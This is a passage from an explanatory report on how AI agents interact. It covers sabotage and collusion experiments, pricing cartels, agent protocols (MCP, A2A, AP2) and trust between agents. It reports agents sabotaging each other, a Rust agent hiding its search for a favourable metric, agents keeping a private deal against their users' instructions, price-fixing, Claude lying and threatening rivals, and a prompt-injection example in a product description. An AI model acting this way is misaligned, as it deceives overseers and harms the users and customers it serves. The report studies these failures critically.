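Anthropic also set up a much less peaceful conflict, modelled on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of one model had access to the same Python program. Each had instructions to rewrite it in a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model.

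With every model, the agents soon treated each other's changes as deliberate interference. They sabotaged each other's work, cut off each other's access and disguised their own programs to protect them. Each instruction would have been harmless if only one agent had received it.

An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and in a truce if all three agreed on a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended by force or were among the dozens still unresolved when time ran out. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

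In many of the successful episodes, the agents recognised that the others had different instructions. They apologised, removed their sabotage and asked a human to decide. This was probably the best outcome available, because a working program in any language is more useful than one that three agents keep breaking.

The 98% describes only how the episodes ended. In some runs with the Mythos models, one agent first won by force and later gave the others their access back. Anthropic concludes that a model's willingness to settle is separate from its other capabilities, and that a more capable model may take forceful action sooner. The 120 episodes repeat a single dispute, so they are good evidence about Mythos 5 in that situation but weaker evidence about other disputes.

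In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents agreed among themselves to hold a contest for the best-performing version of the program, with the losers giving way. The agent writing in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust, and in its reasoning it reminded itself not to appear to be searching for a favourable metric. Its two rivals, which had instructions to use Go and TypeScript, lost and handed over the program. They kept to the agreement, which their users had never seen, instead of following their users' instructions.

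Performance is a reasonable basis for choosing a language, and a contest is better than hours of sabotage. But a user might have asked for TypeScript because her staff know how to maintain it, and her agent had no authority to give that up. Anthropic's definition of a truce requires only the agents' consent, so such a settlement counts as a success. For the losing users, it is uncomfortably close to collusion, because their own agents cooperated with the other side at their expense. Stopping to ask a human also ends the conflict, and it leaves the decision with the people it affects.

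### A price war that did not happen

In the Bertrand pricing model, several sellers offer the same product and customers buy from the cheapest. Anthropic had three to eight agents play the sellers. Each paid a wholesale price of 10 and had the goal of maximising its own profit.

Suppose three sellers buy a product at the experiment's wholesale price of 10, and 100 customers will each pay up to 20 for it (the numbers other than the wholesale price are made up for illustration). If all three sellers charge 20, they share the customers and earn about 333 each. If one charges 19.99, it gets every customer and earns 999, while the others earn nothing. The others then have a reason to charge 19.98, and so on, until the price is barely above 10 and nobody earns much. This is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, because no seller can gain by changing its price alone.

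Over many rounds, cutting the price can earn a seller less than keeping it high, because rivals can retaliate. Suppose one cut sets off a price war that wipes out everyone's profit from then on. The seller that cuts its price earns 999 once. If it and its rivals all keep to 20, it earns 333 every round, which matches 999 after three rounds and exceeds it after four.

More generally, let n be the number of sellers, π the total profit at the high price, and δ the value that a seller places on a unit of profit in the next round compared with one now. If there is no known last round, keeping the high price is worth

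(π/n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / (n(1 − δ))

and undercutting is worth about π. Keeping the price high is therefore at least as good when

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

δ must be at least 0.67 with three sellers and 0.875 with eight. Sellers must be more patient when there are more of them, because each gets a smaller share of the profit and so gains more by taking all of it.

When Anthropic's agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote to the others that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Anthropic then removed all direct communication, but the agents could still see each other's prices on a public board and matched them to the penny.

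### Collusion or ordinary best response?

The agreements on minimum prices are collusion by any definition. Economists would call the behaviour without a private channel tacit collusion only if it kept prices high, because honest competitors match prices too. Customers get nearly all the benefits of competition when three sellers all charge 10.01, but not when they all charge 18. Anthropic reports that the prices matched but not how high they were, so the matching on its own is weak evidence of collusion.

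Showing that each agent was making its best response also doesn't rule out collusion. In a single round, a high price is not a best response, because undercutting pays three times as much. Over many rounds, it can be one if a seller expects rivals to punish a price cut, which is what tacit collusion usually means. The alternative to collusion is that the agents kept prices high by mistake, because they had not worked out that a lower price would pay more.

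*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) studies a market in which firms choose how much to produce rather than what to charge. Agents running on GPT-4 kept average prices 12% to 32% above the equilibrium. The same agents made nearly perfect investment decisions, which the paper takes as proof that they could optimise and were holding back output on purpose rather than by mistake. This inference is weak, because the best investment was almost always the same (20%), while the best output depends on what rivals do and is harder to find.

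Some high prices are clearly mistakes, because raising prices above the level a monopolist would choose reduces the whole cartel's profit. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reviews an experiment with two prompts, neither of which told the agents to collude. Prices rose above the competitive level with both, and with the prompt that stressed long-run profit, they sometimes exceeded the monopoly level too. The other prompt pointed out that a lower price can sell more, and it led to lower prices. This was not new information to the agents with the first prompt, so the wording seems to have changed how they approached the game rather than what they understood about it.

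The strongest evidence for tacit collusion comes from changing the opponents. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient agents settled on prices about 22% above the equilibrium and explained them as a way to avoid price wars. Prices were 36% above it with three agents, 11% with four and 3% with five. The drop at four and five fits the patience condition, but the rise from two to three does not. When the same kind of agent faced Q-learning, an older trial-and-error learning algorithm, prices stayed near the competitive level for all 1,000 rounds. If the agents had overcharged only because of poor arithmetic, they would probably have done so against any opponent.

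*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports high prices even where the cheapest seller gets all the sales, as in the Bertrand game. Standard learning algorithms usually settle near the equilibrium price in that setting, but language-model agents can stay well above it, depending on how a company sets them up and which competitors they face.

Tacit collusion probably explains much of these results, and error explains some of the rest, but customers pay the same either way. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* similarly notes that nobody can verify why human executives keep prices high, so the authorities have to judge them by their conduct.

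Shekkizhar and colleagues had several agents buy vehicles for different people, and none colluded unless their instructions encouraged it. When encouraged, agents running in the Codex and Cursor harnesses agreed on who would bid and who would hold back. Agents running on Claude Opus and Sonnet refused, and one Opus agent correctly identified the plan as bid rigging. A stranger's open request to rig bids may be easier to recognise as wrong than an understanding that develops through friendly remarks about margins. But the games differ in too many other ways to be sure, since these buyers bargained with a seller while Anthropic's agents set prices repeatedly.

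### Remedies that cause other failures

Mixing language-model agents with a different algorithm kept prices competitive, but a difference in training also stopped the two cars from clearing a path for the ambulance. Diversity helps against collusion partly because it makes coordination harder, including coordination that people want.

Anderson describes the same difficulty in training, where teaching agents either to defer or to stand up for themselves carries risks. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator was an important reason they came to defer to other agents, and strong deference to a group's goals makes large-scale collusion more likely. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated contest between vending-machine businesses. The behaviour disappeared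 in Opus 4.8, but Anthropic had dropped both that training and some business-specific training for that model, so it is unclear which had caused the behaviour.

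## Communication protocols: what they settle and what they leave open

In those experiments, the designers decided in advance how the agents' messages would travel. Agents that belong to strangers have no common designer, so they need a protocol, an agreed set of message formats and rules for finding and addressing each other and exchanging tasks. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that before such protocols existed, engineers in finance and supply chains had to write new connecting code for every pairing. Connecting each of 50 buyers' agents to each of 40 sellers' agents this way would require 50 × 40 = 2,000 connections. With a common protocol, each agent implements the rules once, for a total of 90 implementations.

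A shared protocol does not prevent misunderstanding or cheating, any more than a shared language does between people.

### Three standards and who maintains them

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, such as a calendar or a database. Anthropic introduced it in 2024. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, now hosts it. The current version dates from 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the target for the next version.

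Agent2Agent (A2A) connects one agent to another. Google published it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. A competing protocol from IBM merged into it that August. Version 1.0, the first stable version, came out in March 2026, and the project joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation that August.

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that A2A treats the agent being called as opaque. The caller sees only a description of the agent, a task number and the states the task passes through, not the agent's tools, memory, model or plan. An agent that accepts work through A2A will often use MCP to reach the tools it needs.

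The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds payments and runs inside A2A or a shopping protocol. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in without passwords. According to Google, version 0.2 lets agents pay when no human is present, following instructions the user authorised earlier.

### Buying twelve chairs

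Suppose a café owner asks her agent to buy twelve chairs for at most £900. The agent first checks the café's accounts through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a program that makes a tool available to agents. Each request carries the protocol version and a list of what the agent's software can handle, so any copy of the server can answer it without a record of earlier requests. If the server needs a confirmation, it returns a result marked "input required", and the agent's software repeats the request with the answer attached. MCP's *Key Changes* (2026) recommends, but does not require, that the software also send its name and version number with each request. The software supplies these details itself, so they don't prove whose agent it is.

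To contact a seller, the agent downloads the seller's agent card, a file that A2A agents publish at the same path on their owners' websites. This standard path helps only once the agent has chosen a shop. To choose among furniture shops, it still needs a web search, a registry of agents or a list from its owner.

The card names the organisation behind the seller's agent and specifies how callers must prove who they are. Since version 1.0, the seller can also sign the card cryptographically. A valid signature shows that the holder of a certain key issued the card and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the shop has chairs to sell.

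The card also states what the agent can do. Some of these statements are easy to test. For example, an agent that doesn't offer push notifications (updates it sends unprompted) must answer a request for them with a specified error. The skills listed on the card are harder to test because they are short descriptions with examples, which other agents read when deciding where to send work. Ghumare compares the examples to product copy.

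The buyer's agent now sends a message asking for twelve terrace chairs by 1 June. The seller's agent either answers at once or opens a task. An open task can be submitted, working, waiting for information or waiting for authorisation, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. If the seller's agent needs to know the colour, it sets the task to wait for information. The buyer's agent can ask for the state at intervals, keep a connection open for updates, or register a web address to receive them. In each case it learns only what the seller's agent reports, so a task can be marked as completed even if no chairs have been dispatched.

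AP2 handles the payment with mandates, digitally signed records of what someone has authorised. Before going to work, the owner signs two open mandates. The checkout mandate describes the purchase she wants and its limits, and the payment mandate sets the budget and the bank card to use. The shop offers twelve chairs for £840 and signs the offer. The buyer's agent then picks the open mandates that fit and signs a closed version of each with its own key, as in AP2's *Flow Examples*. The closed checkout mandate goes to the shop and covers these exact goods, while the closed payment mandate goes to the companies that handle the payment and covers the exact amount. A cryptographic link between the two prevents anyone from using the payment for a different purchase. To avoid paying twice, the agent may not sign an overlapping mandate unless a receipt shows that the first attempt failed.

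The chairs that arrive are indoor chairs, which will not survive a wet summer. The buyer's agent can't complain within the original task, because A2A returns an error when anyone sends a message to a finished task. It can open a new task and reuse the earlier conversation's ID. A2A's four main objects are cards, tasks, messages and artifacts (the products of a task). None is a refund claim, so the agent has to send the complaint as an ordinary message, which the seller's agent is free to reject. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how the mandates can serve as evidence in a dispute, but a person or institution outside the protocol has to decide who is right.

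### Four layers of agreement

The purchase depends on agreement at four layers. Transport gets messages from one agent to the other in a form both can read. Identity and permission establish whose agent is acting and what it may do. Meaning and commitment determine what a message claims or promises, and what follows if the claim is false or the promise is broken. Incentives give each side a reason to be honest and do the work.

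| Layer | Question in the purchase | What today's standards cover |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | Can the two agents exchange an order and follow its progress? | Nearly everything, through MCP and A2A |
| Identity and permission | Is this the café's agent, and may it spend £840? | The payment, through AP2's mandates; other actions only in part |
| Meaning and commitment | Did the shop promise chairs that can stay outdoors? | Only terms in the signed offer |
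| Incentives | Why would the shop admit that the chairs are for indoor use? | Evidence for disputes, but no penalties or rewards |

Transport is the most mature of the four, though some work remains. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release note reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. The Model Context Protocol roadmap warns that connecting to a server with a hundred tools uses many tokens, because the model has to read the whole list, and that models choose tools less well from longer lists.

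### Whose agent is it?

MCP's permission system relies on a person approving access in a browser. This works when the café owner is at her computer, but less well when her agent runs on a rented server while she is out, or starts a subagent to compare delivery prices. The subagent should be able to read prices but not spend money, and MCP does not yet have a standard way to pass on this narrower permission. MCP's roadmap lists agent identity and delegation among its five priorities, with the stated aim of replacing the long-lived access keys that people paste into programs.

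The United States government is working on the same problem through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE. In February, the NCCoE asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) what counts as strong authentication for an agent, and whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a single task. Companies were already using agents when the NCCoE asked these basic questions, and it received more than 600 responses.

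*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and three colleagues, October 2026) sets out ten principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have an identity separate from those of the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke, and people should become involved when the stakes rise. The rules that set an agent's permissions should sit outside its own decision-making, and organisations should log its actions in a record it cannot change.

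One threat the principles address is the "confused deputy", an agent with legitimate powers that an outsider tricks into misusing them. Suppose the shop's product description contains hidden text instructing any agent that reads it to order a £200 cleaning kit as well. The buyer's agent might comply. If ordinary software checks every payment against the mandate's £900 limit, the resulting £1,040 order will fail even if the model has been tricked. But a £50 kit would bring the total to £890 and pass. A spending limit therefore restricts how much this kind of attack can take but does not prevent it, so the owner would also need a mandate that named the goods precisely.

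NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles, and it plans demonstrations and a practice guide. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still lists the project as soliciting comments ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term federal agencies must now use for AI). The project will produce guidance that organisations can apply using protocols that others maintain.

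### What counts as a promise

Designers of older protocols put more effort into defining what messages mean. Smith's contract net of 1980 had separate messages for announcing a task, bidding for it and awarding the contract. A2A does not define a bid, so to get three quotes a buyer's agent has to open three tasks, ask each seller in ordinary language and work out whether each reply is a firm offer or an estimate.

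The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, tried to define meaning precisely. Every message in its agent communication language has a type, such as inform, request, agree or refuse, and FIPA defined each type by the beliefs and intentions of the agents involved. Suppose a sender s wants to inform a receiver r of some fact p. Writing B_s for "s believes that", the rule is that s may do so only if

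B_s p ∧ ¬B_s(Bif_r p ∨ Uif_r p)

The first part requires the sender to believe p, so a lie breaks the rule. The second part requires the sender not to believe that r already believes p or its opposite (Bif_r p) or leans one way or the other (Uif_r p), since there would then be less reason to inform r. Similarly, the sender of a request must think that the receiver can carry out the action and must not think that the receiver already intends to. Agreeing to a request means informing its sender that one intends to carry it out.

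These definitions give "the chairs can stay outdoors" an exact meaning when the shop's agent sends it as an inform message, but nobody can check whether the agent believes it. The computer scientist Munindar Singh made this objection in 1998 and argued that the meaning of messages should rest on public commitments instead, just as a signed contract binds a person whatever she privately intended. The objection is stronger for language models, because people disagree about whether they have beliefs at all.

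Language models can usually work out what a sentence means, which removes one reason for formal languages, but there is still a need to settle which sentences are binding. In the chair purchase, the outcome of a dispute depends on where the statement about outdoor use appeared. If the shop's signed offer described the chairs as weatherproof, the owner has strong evidence against the shop. If the offer read "indoor dining chair" and her mandate mentioned only twelve chairs and a budget, the records show no fault by the shop, and her dispute is with whoever supplied her agent. The hardest case is one where the shop's agent wrote in a message that the chairs would be fine outdoors, but the signed offer contained only a product code. The message may remain in the task's history, but neither A2A nor AP2 settles whether it was part of the deal.

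A closed mandate is close to what Singh wanted, because anyone with the right key can check it without looking inside the agent. But it covers only promises to buy particular goods at a particular price. Commitments such as "I will tell you if the delivery is going to be late" remain ordinary text. A2A also has no equivalent of Jennings's conventions, the rules for when an agent may reconsider a commitment. An agent can mark a task as failed, but the protocol does not determine whether the agent had a good reason or owes anything for the failure.

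Neither older protocol did much about incentives. Smith's machines belonged to one network with a common purpose, so he didn't need to punish a contractor for making exaggerated claims about its sensors. FIPA's rule for informing assumes that the sender is sincere. A furniture shop may profit from a false claim, and the restraints on it are mostly outside the protocol: consumer law, the card companies' power to reverse payments, and its reputation. A2A would also have carried the sellers' messages about minimum prices in Anthropic's pricing experiment, just as it carries an order for chairs.

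### Do common standards make groups safer?

The argument that they do rests mainly on attribution. Agents often act under shared or borrowed credentials, so after an incident nobody can tell which agent acted, for whom and with what authority. Common standards give every organisation the same places to record these facts. AP2 links its mandates into an audit trail, and Google and Mastercard have developed a compatible standard for logging the actions a user has authorised. MCP's July version documents a common way to attach tracing information to requests, so engineers can follow a task through several systems. Owners who expect investigators to trace a fraud back to them have a reason to supervise their agents.

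This argument is convincing for payments, where banks and card companies already have procedures for disputes and can act on better evidence. It is weaker for other messages, partly because agents can communicate outside approved channels. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face used an unauthorised message board, so a record of approved traffic would not have included their messages there.

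Attribution also depends on organisations using the identity features. The sample A2A server that Ghumare reproduces in JavaScript runs without authentication, and none of his sample cards is signed. Sample code is deliberately simple, so this is weak evidence about what companies do in practice, but it shows that an agent can send and receive A2A tasks without establishing anyone's identity.

The opposing argument is that the same saving in connections lets errors spread more widely. Once 50 buyers' agents can read any seller's card, a wrong delivery time on one card can mislead all 50 on the day it appears. When each connection took custom code, an error reached only the partners who had built a connection, and an engineer had usually looked at both ends. Kim and colleagues' experiments offer some indirect support, since communication errors were most common in the topology with the most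 channels. But the experiments used small teams of cooperating agents and compared topologies rather than protocols.

Easier connection also exposes an agent to attackers. Every card, message and product description from a stranger enters the model's history and can carry hidden instructions. The protocols' own features can create vulnerabilities too. A2A lets a client choose the web address that receives updates, so an attacker could register an address inside the seller's private network and make the seller's agent send requests to machines that outsiders cannot reach. A2A's specification therefore advises agents to refuse private addresses.

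Exposure makes it more likely that something will go wrong, and a record helps after it has. The café owner can keep attribution and reduce her exposure by restricting her agent to signed cards from a list of approved shops. She would then be fairly safe from impostors, but she could no longer buy from a shop she had never heard of, which was much of what the open standard offered her.

Current deployments provide little evidence about dealings between strangers. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that Huawei uses A2A between its phone assistant and the agents inside apps, and that Tencent is connecting its messaging app WeChat in the same way, with authorisation on both sides. These are large companies that chose each other as partners. Their examples show that A2A works at scale between known parties, but not how safe it is when the seller is unknown. The foundation also gives no rates of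 failure or fraud.

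## Trust: when one agent should rely on another

A café owner who lets her agent buy only from approved shops has already decided which sellers it should trust. If the agent deals with other sellers, or works with other agents whose results it can't check, it has to decide how far to rely on them. A signed card helps show whose agent sent a message, but not whether the message is true.

### Competence, willingness and risk

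Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, describe trust as the mental side of delegation, a definition that suits software as well as people. One party has a goal and relies on another to do something towards it. The first party must believe that the other can act and will act, and that relying on the other is necessary or at least better than not doing so. It must also accept the risk that the other will fail. They thought that only something with beliefs and goals could trust. For a language-model agent, "belief" can simply mean the estimate reflected in its decisions.

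They express the degree of trust as a product of three numbers between 0 and 1:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × willingness

Each number measures how strongly the trusting party believes that circumstances will allow the action, that the other can do it, and that the other will. Suppose the café needs a courier and the roads are clear, so opportunity is 1. One courier is very able (0.9) but often drops a job for a better-paid one (0.6). Another is keen (0.9) but has a van that is often too small (0.6). Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.54 for both. A penalty for missed deliveries might make the first courier more reliable, but it would not solve the problem of the second courier's small van. For this reason, Castelfranchi and Falcone object to treating trust as a single probability. They also allow that some losses may be so large that an agent should refuse the risk however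 likely success is.

Good evidence can justify trust in someone who turns out not to be trustworthy, as Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* points out. Trust and trustworthiness also differ from verified identity, which is proof of who an agent is or whom it works for, and from predictability, which means that others can forecast its behaviour. Any of the four can exist without the other three:

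- **Trust:** The café's agent believes a new, unsigned seller whose orders arrive or fail to arrive more or less at random.
- **Trustworthiness:** A seller's agent is honest and skilled, but it has no signed card and no customers yet, and it handles each order in whatever way the circumstances require.
- **Verified identity:** A seller's agent has a valid card from a well-known company, but its delivery dates are so erratic that every buyer checks them.
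- **Predictability:** An anonymous agent always promises delivery two days too early. Buyers add two days, which lets them use its reports without trusting them.

Trustworthiness and predictability are the easiest to confuse. The philosopher Baier (1991) argued in *Trust* that trusting someone means giving her discretion over something one cares about. Her example is a university administrator who spreads every budget cut evenly across departments. The administrator is predictable because she has stopped thinking about what would be good for the university. Baier also thought that trust relies on the other's goodwill. That idea is hard to apply to software, so Castelfranchi and Falcone's account is easier to use here.

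Agents can also trust another agent merely because of its name. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, found that orchestrators still acted on a risky subagent's answer in 72% of the cases where another subagent contradicted it. Of the defences they tested, hiding the subagents' identity labels helped most consistently.

### How many agree, and where they heard it

Suppose an agent has to choose between options A and B, and starts with even odds. Three peers, each right 70% of the time, favour A. A fourth, right 90% of the time, favours B. If the four make their mistakes independently, the agent can multiply the odds by one ratio for each peer, which compares the chance of that peer's answer if A is right with its chance if B is right:

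(0.7 / 0.3)³ × (0.1 / 0.9) = 1.41

Odds of 1.41 to 1 make A 59% likely. But if the three peers merely repeat one source that is right 70% of the time, they supply one piece of evidence between them:

(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.1 / 0.9) = 0.26

A is then only 21% likely. In both cases the agent has received the same four messages, and a simple vote would favour A by three to one. To choose well, the agent needs to know where the reports come from as well as how many agree.

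Even a small doubt about the three peers' independence matters, because three independent peers will all be wrong only 2.7% of the time, while a single source that all three repeat will be wrong 30% of the time. Let q be the chance that the three peers share a source. The chance that all three favour A is 0.343(1 − q) + 0.7q if A is right, and 0.027(1 − q) + 0.3q if B is right. Once the fourth peer's answer is included, A and B are equally likely when q is 1/21. An agent that is 95% sure that the three peers are independent should therefore be almost undecided between A and B.

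Agents often share sources. For example, several may have read the same web page or asked the same subagent. Copies of one model may also make the same mistake without communicating.

### A scout that lies

Agents rarely know how accurate their peers are and must learn this from experience. Anthropic tested how well they do so in an experiment published in August 2026. A listening agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, in a world it could not observe. It relied on four scouts, which were scripts rather than models. Each scout reported on part of the world, such as the speed of a route, and the parts overlapped. One scout was programmed to lie at a fixed rate, in ways that affected the decisions. Nobody told the listener that any scout might be unreliable.

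The overlap made it possible to catch the liar. If two scouts disagree about a road, one of them is wrong, but the listener can't tell which. If a third scout also contradicts one of their reports, the listener should suspect the scout who sent it. Anthropic compared the models with two fixed rules. One averages all the reports despite the contradictions, and the other excludes the liar as soon as two other scouts contradict it.

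On the route task, accuracy fell as the liar lied more often. Mythos 5 stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models fell as low as 62%. Newer models came closer to the rule that excludes the liar, and this order held across the scenarios Anthropic tried.

This is good evidence that some models notice contradictions and act on them without being warned. It is weaker evidence about strategic deception, because the scripted liar did not adapt. An adaptive liar could earn the listener's trust by telling the truth for fourteen decisions, then lie on the fifteenth.

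### A fact that only one agent has

Anthropic's other experiment required agents to believe another agent that contradicted what the rest of the group seemed to know. It used a "hidden profile", the kind of task that the small Llama models failed when each held a few decisive facts. *Consilience* (2026) traces the design to the psychologists Stasser and Titus, who used it with people in 1985. Human groups tend to mention and repeat facts that several members know, and to neglect facts that only one member knows. A meta-analysis from 2012 found that groups given hidden profiles were significantly less likely to reach the right answer than groups whose members all had every fact.

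In Anthropic's version, four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. The facts that all four shared favoured the worse option. Each agent also had facts of its own, which should have settled the choice in favour of the better one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Anthropic ran 400 episodes with each model and counted how often the better option won a majority.

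A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time. Groups running on Mythos 5 succeeded in only about 85% of their 400 episodes, although each group had all the information it needed. Groups running on the other models succeeded in 17% to 36%. If four agents voted by tossing coins, the better option would get at least three votes 31% of the time, so even the best of the other models did little better than coin tosses.

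*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) gives two conditions for a fair test of this kind. An individual with all the facts should be right at least about 80% of the time; otherwise the task is too hard. Agents with only their own facts should be right at most about 20% of the time before they talk; otherwise the task does not depend on pooling information. Anthropic's tasks clearly met the first condition. Anthropic gives no figures for votes before the discussion, so it is hard to know how much talking helped.

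A group can fail this test because an agent never mentions its decisive fact, or because the other agents hear the fact but give it too little weight. Only the second is a failure of trust. Anthropic's figures combine the two, so they do not show how often the second occurred.

### Why more suspicion is not the remedy

It would be natural to respond to the lying scout by making agents more suspicious of everyone. Suppose an agent's other evidence favours A by four to one, and one colleague reports something that favours B. If the agent takes its colleagues to be right 90% of the time, the odds in favour of B become

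(0.9 / 0.1) × (1 / 4) = 2.25

which makes B 69% likely, and the agent switches to B. If its developers make it more suspicious, so that it takes every colleague to be right only 70% of the time, B is 37% likely and the agent stays with A.

A suspicious agent avoids a mistake if its colleague is a lying scout, but makes one if the colleague is the only agent with the deciding fact. The calculation is the same in both cases, so no general level of suspicion can be right for both. Anthropic makes this argument without the arithmetic, and compares the general level of suspicion to a dial that would fix one failure by making the other worse.

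In 2000, Castelfranchi and Falcone described the harms of trusting a partner too much or too little. An overconfident agent chooses bad partners and checks on them too rarely. An agent with too little confidence misses opportunities, checks needlessly, and gives instructions so detailed that the partner cannot use its own knowledge. Their rule is to stop collecting evidence about a partner when more evidence would not be worth the resources needed to collect it.

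Mythos 5 did well in both experiments, so its advantage must come partly from distinguishing between reports, not only from being more or less suspicious of everyone. The experiments do not show how it did this, and in the hidden-profile tasks it worked only with honest copies of itself. A group with both a liar and a lone witness would be a harder test.

### Review and courts

Anthropic suggests that human societies solve this problem partly through institutions. People who lie can lose their good reputation. Courts discount testimony from people with an interest in the case but protect a lone witness, and in peer review, reviewers raise objections to an author's claims. These institutions give people more reason to be honest and a better chance of catching errors, though they don't make people better judges of truth. Anthropic observes that agents have no equivalent institutions yet.

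Review is the easiest of these to copy when someone can check the work. AutoSwarm's supervisors could compare a result with written acceptance conditions, and a code reviewer can run the code. Review is harder when nobody can check the result directly. For such cases, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists several options, including outside auditors and a game in which several agents judge a result and those that give the majority answer share a reward.

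Rewarding the majority is risky in the cases that matter here, because it would reward the three peers that repeated one source and deny the better-informed fourth its share. In a hidden-profile task, an agent that wanted the reward would have a reason to withhold its decisive fact and vote with the others. Requiring each agent to state the facts that only it has before anyone votes would come closer to protecting a lone, better-informed agent, but Anthropic did not test such a rule.

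Tomašev and colleagues also describe a way to settle disputes. An agent that accepts a job puts down a deposit, and the client's payment waits in escrow (an account that neither side controls). The system treats the job as successful unless the client objects within a set period and puts down a matching deposit. If software cannot settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money. The matching deposit discourages false complaints but may also discourage honest clients with little money.

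Somebody has to run such a court. Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents by who governs them. One organisation may govern every agent, several may agree on common rules, or there may be no central authority. A manager can settle disputes inside a company, and a marketplace operator can settle them between its members. On the open internet, a cheated customer may have only the ordinary courts, which can do little unless she finds out who owns the agent.

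### When a good reputation keeps an agent honest

Reputation is a simpler mechanism, because customers can avoid agents with bad records. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reputation, which is a public history, from trust, which is a private judgement about a particular job. An agent with an excellent record on small translations may not be fit to translate a contract. It may also have earned that record by accepting only easy work.

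Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, use a mathematical model to study when the fear of losing a reputation is enough. Suppose a bookkeeping agent handles £10,000 of clients' money a month and charges 6%. If it cheated, it could keep 70% of one month's money. (The percentages are from the paper's simulations, and the amounts are only illustrations.) If income next month is worth a fraction β of the same income now, honest work for ever is worth

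£600 / (1 − β)

which is £12,000 for β = 0.95 and £6,000 for β = 0.9. Cheating brings in £7,000 at once. If cheating would end the business, it pays only for the less patient agent.

A better reputation does not change this comparison, because having ten times as many clients makes both honest work and cheating worth ten times as much. As its business grows, a patient agent has more reason to stay honest and an impatient one has more reason to cheat. A long good record therefore protects a client less than it seems to when the client is about to entrust an agent with far more than its fee could ever repay.

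Cheating becomes more attractive if the agent can return under a new name. Suppose the patient agent cheats once, starts again the next month at no cost and behaves honestly from then on. Cheating then pays if the new identity attracts more than about £4,400 of business a month, which is less than half of what the old one had.

A deposit can make honesty more profitable than cheating. If the impatient agent must forfeit a deposit of 20% of the money it handles when it cheats, cheating brings in only £5,000. If tying up that £2,000 costs an honest agent £20 a month, honest work is still worth £5,800. But the reward for honesty shrinks further if the deposit is large or the agent could have used the money profitably elsewhere. A deposit also requires someone to decide whether the agent has cheated, so a court is needed again.

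The model assumes that the agent carefully calculates profit, which may be truer of the agent's owner than of the language model. No data from real markets accompanies the model.

### Copies, replacements and fake customers

ERC-8004 is a public registry that lets anyone register an agent on a blockchain and lets customers leave feedback. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined its records on three blockchains from its launch in January to mid-May. More than 170,000 agents had registered, but only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had a valid entry with at least one service.

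Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of the reviewers as coordinated fake accounts. Removing those accounts' feedback left 16% to 87% of the rated agents with no valid feedback. The registry forbids owners to rate their own agents, but at typical submission costs, someone with many accounts could post a thousand reviews for $3 to $55. Those reviews would all come from one source, as with the three peers, but this source would also have an interest in the answer.

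The study covers the first months of a new system, and a pattern of coordinated behaviour does not prove fraud in each case. The study is strong evidence against relying on these particular scores, but reputation may work better elsewhere. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) cites research in which gossip and reputation kept groups of agents cooperating even when feedback was unreliable. It adds that researchers have not fully worked out how to connect an agent's user, its code and the person responsible for it in a way that others can verify.

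That connection matters because a reputation normally belongs to one lasting individual, and an agent need not be one. Its owner can do several things that nobody can do with a human bookkeeper:

- **Copy it.** A hundred copies can share one good record. If the record shows real skill, it is relevant to all of them, but they may also share a flaw that the original never had occasion to reveal.
- **Replace it.** The owner can abandon an agent with a bad record and start a new one with none.
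- **Rebuild it.** The owner can keep the name and change the model, the instructions or the tools. The record then describes an agent that no longer exists.
- **Sell it.** Identities in ERC-8004 are transferable tokens, so a buyer can acquire a name whose good record someone else earned.

*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that methods for proving that an account belongs to a unique human do not work for agents, because agents have no bodies and cost almost nothing to duplicate. There is no agreed test for whether two apparent agents are the same agent.

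Evidence of an agent's ability should be tied to its particular combination of model, harness and tools, and should count for less when any of them changes. Evidence of honesty should be tied to the person or company that answers for the agent, because that party decides whether to cheat and would profit from it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) makes a related distinction between ownership, which identifies the person responsible, and delegation, which lets an agent act for a limited time.

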